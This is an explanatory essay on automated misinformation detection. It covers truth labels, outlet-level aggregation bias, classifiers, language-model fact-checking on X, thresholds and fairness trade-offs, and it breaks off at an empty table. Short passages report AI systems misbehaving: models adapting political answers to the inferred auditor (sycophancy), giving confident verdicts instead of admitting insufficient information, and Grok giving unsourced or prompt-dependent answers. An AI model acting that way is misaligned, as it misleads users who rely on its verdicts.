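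Asking raters to search for evidence seems to improve their judgments. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) had liberals, moderates and conservatives rate 368 articles. Some only read the article, while others first had to search for evidence and link to the best they found. Searching reduced disagreement between liberals and conservatives. A panel of sixteen or more people who had searched predicted a journalist's rating better than three other journalists could. Resnick and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Godel and colleagues in which crowds did worse than a single journalist, so crowd rating does not work equally well in every form.

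These tests score a panel by its agreement with fact-checkers or journalists, so they cannot show that it is fairer than fact-checkers. In the trial by Allen and colleagues, Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on non-political articles. That could mean the Democrats in the sample were better judges or that they shared the fact-checkers' outlook. Averaging the panel's ratings removes one side's bias only if the other side has an equal and opposite one. Allen and colleagues also point out that the two American parties are about the same size, and that elsewhere a majority might rate falsehoods about an ethnic minority as true.

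Users' ratings are even cheaper, and they are plentiful. Wack and Warren report that X's public data contained 3.1 million Community Notes and 235 million ratings of them by October 2026. But users rate whether a note is helpful, not whether the post is false. They also choose what to rate, and Allen and colleagues suspect that this makes such systems easier for organised groups to manipulate than a panel whose members receive articles at random.

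Gaps in the data could make a classifier less accurate even if nobody cheats. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's sample of posts questioned by at least one user, 15.6% had received a note and 3.3% had one on display. A developer who labelled every post without a displayed note as legitimate would include many unexamined falsehoods under that label. X displays only notes that mark a post as misleading, although contributors had also written 2,981 notes marking questioned posts as accurate. Those hidden notes would supply useful examples of true posts that look doubtful, but X's rules do not let them earn the "Helpful" status that would show other users agreed.

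### Choosing between models trained on outlet ratings

Source-level labels make very large training sets possible, but they also make a model's test score hard to interpret. Suppose a company trains two models on articles from 200 outlets and tests them on articles that it held back from training. One model agrees with the labels 90% of the time and the other 75%. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented.)

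The company then runs both models on 100,000 new articles, and their labels differ on 20,000. The only labels are reliable and unreliable, so for each of those articles, one of the models is wrong. The choice of model therefore determines how those articles are treated, and the obvious way to choose is by accuracy.

Suppose the labels rate ten right-leaning outlets unreliable and only three left-leaning ones. The more closely a model matches these labels, the more closely it will usually match any skew in them, so a more accurate model will probably also be harsher on right-leaning outlets. Its higher accuracy against the labels cannot show whether the skew is justified. The same problem affects any system tested against outlet ratings, including a language model that searches for evidence.

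### A true article with a bad label

Even a fair outlet rating will be wrong for many of the articles labelled with it. Researchers use the term "aggregation bias" for applying a label that describes a group to each of its members.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 100 articles from each of two outlets. The *Clarion*, rated unreliable, published 20 false articles and 80 true ones. The *Courier*, rated reliable, published two false articles and 98 true ones. In the training data, all 100 *Clarion* articles are labelled "misinformation" and all 100 *Courier* articles are labelled "reliable".

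If the classifier learns to reproduce these labels perfectly, its builders will report an accuracy of 100%. Measured against the truth of each article, its precision is only 20%, because 20 of the 100 articles it flags are false. It also flags 80 of the 178 true articles, a false positive rate of 45%. Its recall is 91%, since it catches 20 of the 22 false articles, but the two it misses are the ones that readers of a trusted paper are most likely to believe.

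Suppose both outlets printed the same Associated Press report about a bridge closure. This is realistic, since Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often republish agency copy. The two texts are identical but have opposite labels, so the classifier can only tell them apart by traces of the outlet, such as its name in the text or the layout of its pages. In other articles, the traces would include favourite subjects and political vocabulary. If most of the badly rated outlets in the training data lean right, phrases common on the right will help predict the label "misinformation". The classifier may then flag a careful conservative newspaper that uses the same phrases, despite its good rating.

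Lin and colleagues acknowledge that no outlet publishes articles of uniform quality, and defend source-level labels as trading some precision for scale. This is reasonable for a researcher estimating how much low-quality news a million people see, because many of the errors will cancel out, but it is much harder to defend to someone whose true article has received a warning. Lin and colleagues also suggest using the ratings to choose which articles human fact-checkers look at, which would at least mean that a person reviews an article before it is penalised.

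### Two readings of the skew

In practice, outlets with more conservative audiences tend to get lower quality ratings. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found a correlation of −0.35 between the composite quality scores and how conservative each outlet's audience was. This is a fairly weak relationship, so there are still plenty of well-rated conservative outlets and badly rated liberal ones. *Affective and interactional polarization align across countries* (2023) found that in six Western countries, people on the right also shared lower-rated outlets on Twitter than people on the left did. But its ratings came from NewsGuard, and anyone who thinks NewsGuard is biased against the right would expect that result.

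Critics read the skew as a sign of biased raters. Journalists and academics produce most of the ratings, and may be quicker to notice errors that offend their own politics. The criteria could also unintentionally disadvantage newer outlets, because long-established newspapers are more likely to have a corrections page and a clear separation between news and opinion. If more conservative readers have moved to newer outlets, those outlets will lose points for reasons that have little to do with the truth of their articles. Agreement among the six sets of ratings doesn't rule out shared bias, because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, a bias common to all the raters would survive in the composite.

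The opposing view is that badly rated outlets on the right really do publish more falsehoods. Ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which is harder to accuse of leaning left, give this view some support. *Public versus Less-Public News Engagement on Facebook* (2023) explains that at least three Ad Fontes analysts, with a mix of left, right and centre, rate each article. In the figures that Lin and colleagues publish, Ad Fontes gave the New York Times 0.81, Fox News 0.61 and Breitbart, a right-wing site, 0.51. But it also gave Raw Story, a left-wing site, 0.53, almost level with Breitbart, while another set of ratings gave Raw Story 0.38 and Breitbart zero. These few outlets suggest that both views could be partly right, with a real difference that some raters exaggerate.

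*@Grok Is This True?*, a study of requests to AI assistants on X, found that both Grok and its competitor Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. The study describes this as consistent with earlier work using fact-checkers and crowds. However, the models' ratings do not independently confirm the human ratings, because the models rely on much of the same journalism as the human raters.

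A better test would compare outlets with the same rating but different politics. If the ratings are fair, a right-leaning and a left-leaning outlet that both score 50 should publish about the same share of false articles. If the raters are unfair to the right, the right-leaning outlet should publish a smaller share. Researchers would have to remove the outlets' names and draw the articles at random, because fact-checkers' own selections are part of the dispute. Politically balanced panels could then search for evidence and judge each article. At the price Allen and colleagues paid, rating 100 articles from each of 50 outlets would cost about $4,500, plus the cost of the searching. Lin and colleagues could not settle the question because they compared ratings only with other ratings.

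Proving that the ratings are fair would not make it fair to apply them to single articles. If more of the badly rated outlets lean right, more of the true articles that wrongly inherit a bad label will also come from the right. A conservative writer with an accurate story in the *Clarion* would have good reason to complain, even if the paper had printed many false stories.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

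Researchers still use source-level labels, mostly in a more careful form. *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025) says that labels for individual articles would be preferable, but that rating tens of thousands by hand is difficult. It instead gives each article its website's composite score. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) uses the same composite to train a model on links shared on Telegram, a messaging app. The model predicts the reliability of the website, not the article, so its labels at least describe what it predicts. Websites scoring below 0.33 are labelled "unreliable", those from 0.33 to 0.66 "questionable", and those above 0.66 "reliable".

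The middle category removes some of the harshest results of a single cut-off. Fox News (0.53) and the liberal channel MSNBC (0.59) both count as questionable. But Breitbart (0.30) and Newsmax (0.29), on the right, fall just below the lower cut-off, while Raw Story (0.46) and Daily Kos (0.41), on the left, stay above it. Combining several sets of ratings limits the effect of one eccentric rater on an outlet's score, but it has not removed the political skew from these examples.

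Other projects put more work into each label. *NewsBench* records the experts' reasons alongside their verdicts and has more senior experts settle disputed cases. It also uses AI judges, and senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that an AI judge had flagged as false but the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For example, one claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. Software can therefore help find mistakes in its own ground truth. But this kind of review can catch only falsehoods that the experts missed. To protect legitimate speech, builders would also need to review claims that the experts marked false and the AI judged true.

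As language models have taken over more of the work, human verdicts have also been used to test them. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each of more than 6,000 claims. A model that answers "False" where PolitiFact rated the claim "Pants on Fire" has not matched the rating, although both judge the claim untrue. Builders who pick the model with the best score on such a test are choosing the one whose ratings best match PolitiFact's, even if it was never trained on a PolitiFact verdict.

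On X, users' reactions now help to shape AI-written notes. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model that writes Community Notes on the platform, where users decide whether a note is helpful. The model is instructed to read the top comments for signs that a post is satire or may be misleading, and to return no evidence if it can't find enough. Reading the comments should help it avoid correcting some jokes, but it also gives a post's opponents a chance to influence the model before it has looked at any evidence. Rating a bad note afterwards does not undo all the damage, whoever wrote it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a proposed note that wrongly challenged MSNBC's footage of a "No Kings" protest and spread as a screenshot before users had finished rating it.

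## How classifiers and language models reach a verdict

Once its builders have chosen the truth labels, a system must predict the labels of new posts. Classifiers mostly use a post's wording, its source and the way it spreads. Matching software looks for an existing fact-check of the same claim. Language models use what they learned in training, a web search, or both. Only matching and searching compare the claim with outside evidence. Researchers call wording, source and spread proxies, because they often accompany falsehood but do not make a claim false.

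In a hypothetical case, a woman in a small town posts "They KNEW about the lead in our water and said NOTHING!!!" and links to a local blog that published the water company's leaked test results. Her post is true, but each method could get it wrong for a different reason.

### Writing style

A style classifier turns a text into numbers, such as how many words are emotional or how often the writer uses capitals. In training, it gives each feature a weight, which is positive if the feature is more common in posts labelled "misinformation" and negative if it is more common in the rest. To judge a new post, a simple style classifier adds up the weights of the features it finds, plus a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s)).

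Suppose the constant is −1, and the weights are 1.2 for words in capitals, 0.8 for repeated exclamation marks and −1.5 for naming an official source. The woman's post adds up to −1 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. A reporter might write "The water company's test results show that managers knew about the lead". That sentence adds up to −1 − 1.5 = −2.5, which gives a score of 0.08. Both make the same claim, but a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the woman's version.

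Neural networks learn their own features from the training text and can pick up subtler patterns, but it is harder to see what they have learned. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *[SoK] The Challenges of Machine Learning for Trust and Safety*, reviewed 248 papers on automated detection from 2009 to 2023. About 70% of those that reported results claimed accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Yet every method for classifying whole news articles relied on proxies instead of checking facts. The review largely leaves out language models, so it is best read as a history of earlier classifiers.

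Xiao and Mayer also rebuilt three published systems, including a 2021 neural network that classified news articles by their text. Its main training set held 45,000 articles, half true and half false, and all the true ones came from Reuters. On this set, the network was right 99.5% of the time. On 804 articles about the Syrian war, it was right 52.1% of the time, slightly worse than calling every article true.

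The researchers then collected 100 genuine articles from Reuters and 100 from the New York Times. The network correctly classified 73% of the Reuters articles and 67% of the New York Times articles, so it labelled roughly three in ten genuine articles fake. For the last test, the researchers changed names and statistics and reversed the meaning of verbs in half of the articles, but kept the style the same. Accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. The network had apparently learned to recognise a style of writing, and could not tell true reports from false ones written in the same style.

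An article's topic can also cause a classifier to make mistakes. In 42% of the article-level papers, researchers trained and tested their system on the same subject, such as the 2016 US election or the Boston Marathon bombing. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning which names and phrases were common in hoaxes about that subject. It may later flag an accurate article that uses them, including one that debunks a hoax.

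A classifier could also learn to treat dialect as a sign of unreliability. If all the reliable examples in its training data are edited newspaper prose, the spelling and grammar of a regional or minority dialect will be more common among the unreliable ones. Researchers have raised similar concerns about racial bias in hate-speech detection. The effect is plausible for misinformation but seems largely untested.

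There is a reasonable case for using style as a clue. Some researchers think that misleading texts have a recognisable style, including more emotional language and a smaller vocabulary, and a weak clue may be good enough for deciding what a person reviews first. But writers can change their style to avoid detection. Only one of the article-level papers tested its system against people trying to evade it, and accuracy dropped from over 80% to about 50%. Professional propagandists can learn to write like Reuters, which an angry resident probably won't think to try.

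### Source and sharing network

Other classifiers rely less on the text and more on its source. The simplest use the outlet's rating, which causes problems because every article from that outlet gets the same label. More elaborate ones try to predict ratings for unrated outlets. The second system that Xiao and Mayer rebuilt, from 2018, did this for 1,066 news websites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check as its ground truth. It combined sample articles with each site's Wikipedia page, social media accounts, web address and traffic.

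Most of this extra information added little. In 11 of 12 tests, the system did about as well with only the articles and the Wikipedia text, so it was mainly another text classifier. The credibility ratings in its training data were also strongly correlated with the political bias ratings, so it could have predicted credibility quite well from a site's politics alone.

Systems that analyse the sharing network treat accounts as points and interactions between them as lines. They look for unusual patterns, such as many accounts sharing a post within minutes, or a post that travels mainly through accounts with a record of spreading hoaxes, and use these patterns as a proxy for whether the post is false. If the woman's neighbours all share her post in one evening, and a few of them have shared vaccine rumours before, it may look much like a coordinated campaign. Methods that depend on a post going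 viral also can't catch a falsehood early, when a warning would help most.

The third rebuilt system looked for troll accounts on Reddit, starting from a list of known Russian ones. It used six measures of how much an account interacted with those trolls or posted the same things. Only one measure, based on commenting under posts where trolls had also commented, was consistently right more than 60% of the time when used alone. Most of the others did no better than chance. A user who often argues with trolls would also score highly on several of these measures. Some systems also estimate a user's party or race from the account, which Xiao and Mayer warn could reinforce existing biases.

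Platforms may do better than these academic systems because they can see private account information that researchers can't. The best-known lists of troll accounts came from investigators who had such information and did much of the work by hand. But companies that sell detection services generally don't publish their code or training data, so outsiders have little way to check whether their systems do better. The methods that Xiao and Mayer found most promising used openly stated proxies and passed suspicious posts to human fact-checkers.

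### Matching a post to an earlier fact-check

Matching software looks for a fact-checker's existing verdict on a claim instead of judging whether the claim is true. For text, it converts the new post and each fact-check into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. It then measures how closely the lists point in the same direction, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in exactly the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

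Such a search can work very well when a matching fact-check exists. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, built a search tool from summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. They tested it only on claims that PolitiFact had checked, and the right summary was among the top three results 96% of the time. Most posts on a platform, however, have no matching fact-check.

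The software can match a post to a fact-check of a different claim because the two are worded similarly. "The company knew about the lead" and "The company did not know about the lead" share nearly all their words, and their embeddings may be very close. The woman's post could also match an old fact-check about a false lead scare in another town. If the platform requires high similarity, it will miss reworded copies of hoaxes, as Meta's software missed the Duterte video because of its added song, but lowering the requirement will attach verdicts on other claims to true posts.

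A language model can read the matched article and decide whether it applies, which should help. But the models in the study were poor at recognising when they lacked the right article. They often gave a verdict when they should have chosen "Not enough information", one of the answers they were allowed to give.

### What a language model already knows

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a vast amount of text. When it assesses a claim without searching, its answer depends on patterns it learned from that text. It has no list of facts to consult and no record of where it learned something. It will probably do well on a famous claim that many articles discussed and badly on one about a small town's water supply, especially if the events happened after its training ended.

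To measure how well models can rate claims from this stored knowledge, DeVerna and colleagues ran the 15-model PolitiFact test that the Stanford Cyber Policy Center summarised. They scored each model by macro F1, the unweighted average of its F1 scores for the six ratings. The table gives results for some of the models on 6,137 claims.

| Model | Unaided | With web search | With PolitiFact summaries, no search |
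|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | Not tested | 0.38 |

Unaided, the standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4o picked the right rating for 27% of the claims, while always answering "False" would have been right for 31%. The models could also decline to judge, which seems to have counted against them. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer, gained only 0.06 on average. The best, OpenAI's o1, reached 0.38.

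The models probably performed better in practice than these scores suggest, because most of the difficulty is in telling neighbouring ratings apart. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3, a much older model, matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts after the researchers merged them into true and false. But a platform still needs the finer distinctions if its penalties depend on the exact rating.

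The test measures agreement with PolitiFact, not truth. Its prompts also identified who made each claim, to help the models decide. This is realistic, since readers usually know who is speaking, but it encourages another shortcut. A model could learn to associate a certain politician with "False" ratings and give that answer regardless of the statement.

### Politics in the training text and in the instructions

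A language model may pick up the political leanings of the text it was trained on. Feng, Park and colleagues tested this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They trained existing models further on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then taught them to detect hate speech and misinformation. The models given left-leaning text tended to be better at catching misinformation from right-leaning outlets, and vice versa. These models were far smaller than the ones companies use now, so the size of the effect may not carry over. An overall accuracy score can hide this kind of bias, because a model that is too strict with one side and too lenient with the other may still get a normal score.

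Builders can produce a similar effect without retraining. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six freely available models personas, which are short descriptions of a person whose point of view the model should adopt. They had each model answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they kept 400 personas that produced extreme answers, then had the model judge in character whether posts were hateful.

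Personas barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B was right 80.8% of the time without a persona and 81.3% with one, averaged over all the extreme personas. The differences appeared on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. With left-wing personas, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, flagged 65% of the posts attacking Democrats and 56% of those attacking Republicans. With right-wing personas, it flagged 49% of those attacking Democrats and 68% of those attacking Republicans. A smaller model from the same family flagged more posts when given left-wing personas than right-wing ones, whichever group the posts attacked.

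The study concerns hate speech, where judgements are more subjective than on most factual claims, and it deliberately used extreme personas. Platforms are unlikely to instruct their moderation software to judge posts as a committed partisan would. But companies do write standing instructions for their models that users never see, and a milder slant in those could go unnoticed if the company checks only overall accuracy.

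Measuring a model's own political leanings is also difficult. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5, and argues that such audits pick up the model's tendency to adapt its answers to whoever seems to be asking. A questionnaire result may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model would treat a post about taxes.

### Searching for evidence

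Web search should make up for outdated or missing knowledge, and it helped some models a great deal. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.76 in the PolitiFact test. But 46% of its answers with search linked to the PolitiFact article whose verdict it was supposed to predict, so much of the improvement may have come from looking up the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly worse with search, probably because it hardly used it. Only 14 of its 6,137 answers contained a link.

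The highest scores came when DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles, found with the matching search. Macro F1 rose by 233% on average, more than tripling. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the result shows that most models can find and apply a verdict they are given. That would be useful for labelling copies of a known hoax, but it doesn't show that the models could weigh the evidence for a new claim. Even with the verdicts, the best system in the study, which combined GPT-4o's web search with the summaries, labelled only 64% of the "Pants on Fire" claims correctly.

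The researchers also looked at which sources the two GPT models cited. They scored each outlet from −1 to +1, according to whether Democrats or Republicans had shared it on Twitter. The cited sources leaned Democratic, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact, the most cited. NewsGuard gave most of the sources high reliability ratings. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the search tools favour liberal outlets or whether reliable outlets have more liberal audiences. The scores reflect who shares an outlet and do not measure whether its articles are slanted. But a model that relies mostly on outlets with liberal audiences would have more trouble verifying a true story that only conservative outlets had covered.

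A search can also return the falsehood itself. The British fact-checkers Full Fact asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing articles that debunked them. Before publication, one chatbot supported its wrong answer with links to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks. Afterwards, Grok and one version of Gemini used the new fact-check to identify AI-generated pictures of Earth, but two other versions of Gemini still answered incorrectly. So a published correction helps only if a model finds it and gives it enough weight.

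All the models in the PolitiFact test date from early 2025 or before, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Tests from 2026 are less thorough. For its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, about ten false claims in the news in January. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods more than 28% of the time. Ten claims is a small sample, and because all of them were false, a chatbot that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The audit therefore did not measure how often chatbots call true claims false.

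Particle News describes a larger test by Lenz Research, in which five systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated 1,000 user-submitted claims as "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". All five agreed on only 328 claims, and on 343 at least two systems gave verdicts two or more categories apart. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, higher than the 0.39 that human experts reached in *NewsBench*, though the tasks were different. Newer models seem to have much the same trouble with ambiguous claims as people do. A platform's choice of model could therefore decide the verdict on perhaps a third of claims like these.

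### Asking a chatbot on X

Users on X can get an AI verdict on almost any post by replying with a question such as "@grok is this true?" Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers publicly under the question. Indicator reports that this question was the most common message to Grok in the six months after its launch on the platform. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

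The study compared the bots with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers on 54.5% of its ratings and Perplexity on 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64% of the time. Wack and Warren report in a revised version, which used 188 posts, that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% among the fact-checkers. The two results may not be comparable, because the earlier version found that Grok did better when researchers queried it directly than when it answered on X. The bots' agreement rates were fairly close to the fact-checkers' own in both versions, but the fact-checkers often disagreed with one another on these posts.

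The bots also disagree with each other. They gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and for 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. People who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans, and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Both groups more often question posts by Republicans. Since users choose which posts to question, the bots' harsher ratings of Republicans' posts cannot show how accurate each party's posts are in general, or whether the bots treat the two parties equally.

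Republicans' preference for Grok may stem partly from Musk's promotion of it as an alternative to "woke" AI. However, PsyPost describes a study in which Grok judged political claims much as other leading models did, and rated the claim that Donald Trump is truthful as false. Defenders can take this as a sign that evidence affects Grok's verdicts more than Musk's politics do, though the models could also share a bias.

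A chatbot's verdict can also depend on how the question is worded. The Quint, an Indian news site, followed an argument on X over a post that used an education survey to compare the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. Grok endorsed the post as "just numbers talking", and Perplexity at first agreed. Another user then rephrased the question and got a different answer, and a more detailed question produced the answer that the comparison might be misleading. The figures were apparently real, so the problem was missing context. A bot asked only whether the numbers are true can easily miss this, and a user with an agenda can keep rephrasing the question until the answer suits them.

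Breaking news is especially difficult because there may be no reliable reports to find yet. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the larger war that began in February 2026, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly by citing fact-checkers. In the sample that Wack and Warren collected in early 2026, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it replied about, though it gave a mixed verdict on another 20%.

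Most of these answers are also hard to check. Only 30.4% named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches and 9.8% gave no evidence. If Grok wrongly told the woman's neighbours that her post about the lead was false, they would usually have no source to check, and she would have no specific evidence to dispute. X is more cautious with AI-written Community Notes, which users must rate before they appear on a post, but this takes longer. Half of Grok's answers arrived within 59 seconds, whereas the typical note on a questioned post appeared more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok about it.

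## Setting the threshold and counting the true posts it catches

The threshold a platform chooses largely determines how many true posts its system flags. That number can be large even for an accurate system, because most posts are not misinformation.

### Why an accurate system can flag mostly true posts

Suppose a platform runs a classifier on 1,000,000 posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are false. The classifier has a recall of 90%, so it flags 9,000 of the false posts. Its false positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 true ones. Only about 15% of the 58,500 flagged posts are misinformation, although the classifier classifies about 95% of all posts correctly.

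True posts outnumber false ones by 99 to 1 here, so 5% of the true posts is many more posts than 90% of the false ones. If the engineers could cut the false positive rate to 0.5% without losing recall, the classifier would flag 4,950 true posts and its precision would rise to 65%, which means more than a third of its flags would still be wrong.

Precision also depends on which posts the platform runs the classifier on. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) estimated the prevalence of misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain in October 2025. Fact-checkers judged 500 posts per platform and country, and posts with more views were more likely to enter the sample. Prevalence ranged from about 1% on LinkedIn to about 25% on TikTok. The researchers searched for keywords on five subjects that attract falsehoods,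 such as health and migration, so these figures are not shares of everything people post.

If 25% of posts were false, the classifier with the 5% false positive rate would flag 225,000 false posts and 37,500 true ones in every million, a precision of 86%. A platform can therefore improve precision a lot by checking only posts on risky subjects, or only posts that users have reported. The gain would probably be smaller in practice because the false positive rate would also rise, since a true post about vaccine side effects looks more like misinformation than a holiday photo does.

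### What a higher threshold gives up

Cutting false positives without losing recall takes a better classifier. A platform that simply raises the threshold on the one it has will flag fewer true posts but also miss more false ones. The table shows how this might look for the same million posts. (The thresholds and their effects are invented.)

| Threshold | False posts flagged | False posts missed | True posts flagged | Precision |
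|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| 0.8 | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 990 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.8 catches 3,000 more false posts and flags 8,910 more true ones, or about three true posts for each extra false one. Lowering it again to 0.5 catches another 2,000 false posts but flags about 20 more true posts for each one.

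The table also shows that a score is not necessarily a probability. Only about 5% of the posts that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are misinformation. This can easily happen when developers train a classifier on a collection that is half true and half false, as many do, and then run it on a platform where falsehoods are rare. They can correct this by calibrating the scores, which means adjusting them so that, for example, about 70% of the posts that score 0.7 are misinformation.

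Meta seems to have made this kind of tradeoff in early 2025, though not for misinformation. After it relaxed its enforcement, it reported half as many mistakes, but the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta attributed the rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes and partly to people sharing more such content.

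### Two parties and three kinds of equality

Suppose supporters of two parties, Orange and Purple, each publish 100,000 posts, and that 2% of Orange posts and 1% of Purple posts are false. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for both parties.

| | Orange | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| False posts | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| False posts flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| True posts flagged | 980 | 990 |
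| All flags | 2,580 | 1,790 |
| Precision | 62% | 45% |

Orange supporters can correctly complain that the platform flags their posts 44% more often than Purple supporters' posts, and Purple supporters can correctly complain that 55% of the flags on their posts are mistakes, compared with 38% for Orange. The platform can reply, also correctly, that it flags 1% of true posts and 80% of false ones, whoever wrote them.

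The platform cannot remove both complaints by adjusting the software, because the four measures are tied together:

false positive rate = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

This follows from the definitions. Recall times prevalence gives the false posts the system flags, as a share of all posts. Multiplying that by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the true posts it flags, also as a share of all posts, and dividing by (1 − prevalence) gives them as a share of all true posts, which is the false positive rate. For Orange, the formula gives 0.0204 × 0.6125 × 0.8, or 1%. If two groups have the same recall and precision but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives or catches nothing.

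Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a paper about scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for the scores themselves in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If the scores are calibrated for both parties, so that a 0.7 means the same for an Orange post as for a Purple one, then Orange posts will score higher on average than Purple ones among true posts, among false posts, or both, unless the same share of each party's posts is false or the scores predict perfectly.

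Each remedy creates a new inequality. To raise Purple's precision to 62% at the same recall, the platform would have to halve Purple's false positive rate to about 0.5%, and it would then flag true Orange posts at twice the rate of true Purple ones. To equalize the number of flags, it could cancel 790 Orange flags. If it chose them at random, about 490 would be on false posts, and Orange's recall would drop from 80% to just over 55%.

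In the American dispute, conservatives who object that platforms penalise them more often are judging fairness by equal numbers of flags. Defenders of the platforms judge it by equal error rates, and argue that the numbers differ because conservatives share more misinformation, as several studies have found. Equal precision matters most to readers, who need to know how far to trust a warning. If the defenders are right about who shares more misinformation, liberals would have the complaint about precision, because with equal error rates a larger share of the warnings on their posts would be wrong.

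Equal error rates seem the most defensible standard for the people who post, because those who tell the truth then run the same risk of being flagged whichever party they support. But this standard depends heavily on the accuracy of the fact-checkers' labels. Suppose that 500 of the 2,000 Orange posts labelled false are in fact true, and that the classifier flagged 400 of them. Its false positive rate for Orange is then 1.4% (1,380 of 98,500 true posts), while Purple's is still 1%. The platform would measure 1% for both. A conservative critic who thinks fact-checkers lean left can therefore make a stronger argument than pointing to the number of flags, and the platform can't rebut it by showing equal error rates on the fact-checkers' labels.

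The identity also does not justify every gap. A classifier could both flag true Orange posts more often and be less precise on Orange posts, and a platform has no mathematical need to accept that combination.

### What platforms disclose about their errors

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in December 2024 that "our error rates are too high" and that the company penalised too many people unfairly (reported in The Hill's *Meta says harmless content is mistakenly taken down 'too often'*). Five weeks later, Kaplan estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the estimate excluded actions against large-scale spam.

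In 2019, outside experts commissioned by Facebook urged the company to publish its precision and recall. It began publishing a worldwide precision figure in December 2025. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, and the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, together over half a million a day.

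Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision by mid-2026 at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. But in late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

These figures combine everything Meta removes, including nudity, drug sales and harassment, so none is specific to misinformation. They also count only removals, whereas Meta mostly handles misinformation with warnings and demotion. A true post that Meta demoted by mistake would not appear in its precision figure.

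The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation. Since the second half of 2025, the largest have had to give accuracy, precision and recall in a standard format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the results in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Here are four of them, again for all policies together. The last column is the share of posts that broke the rules, which the platforms did not report but which the other three figures imply.

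| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of rule-breaking posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
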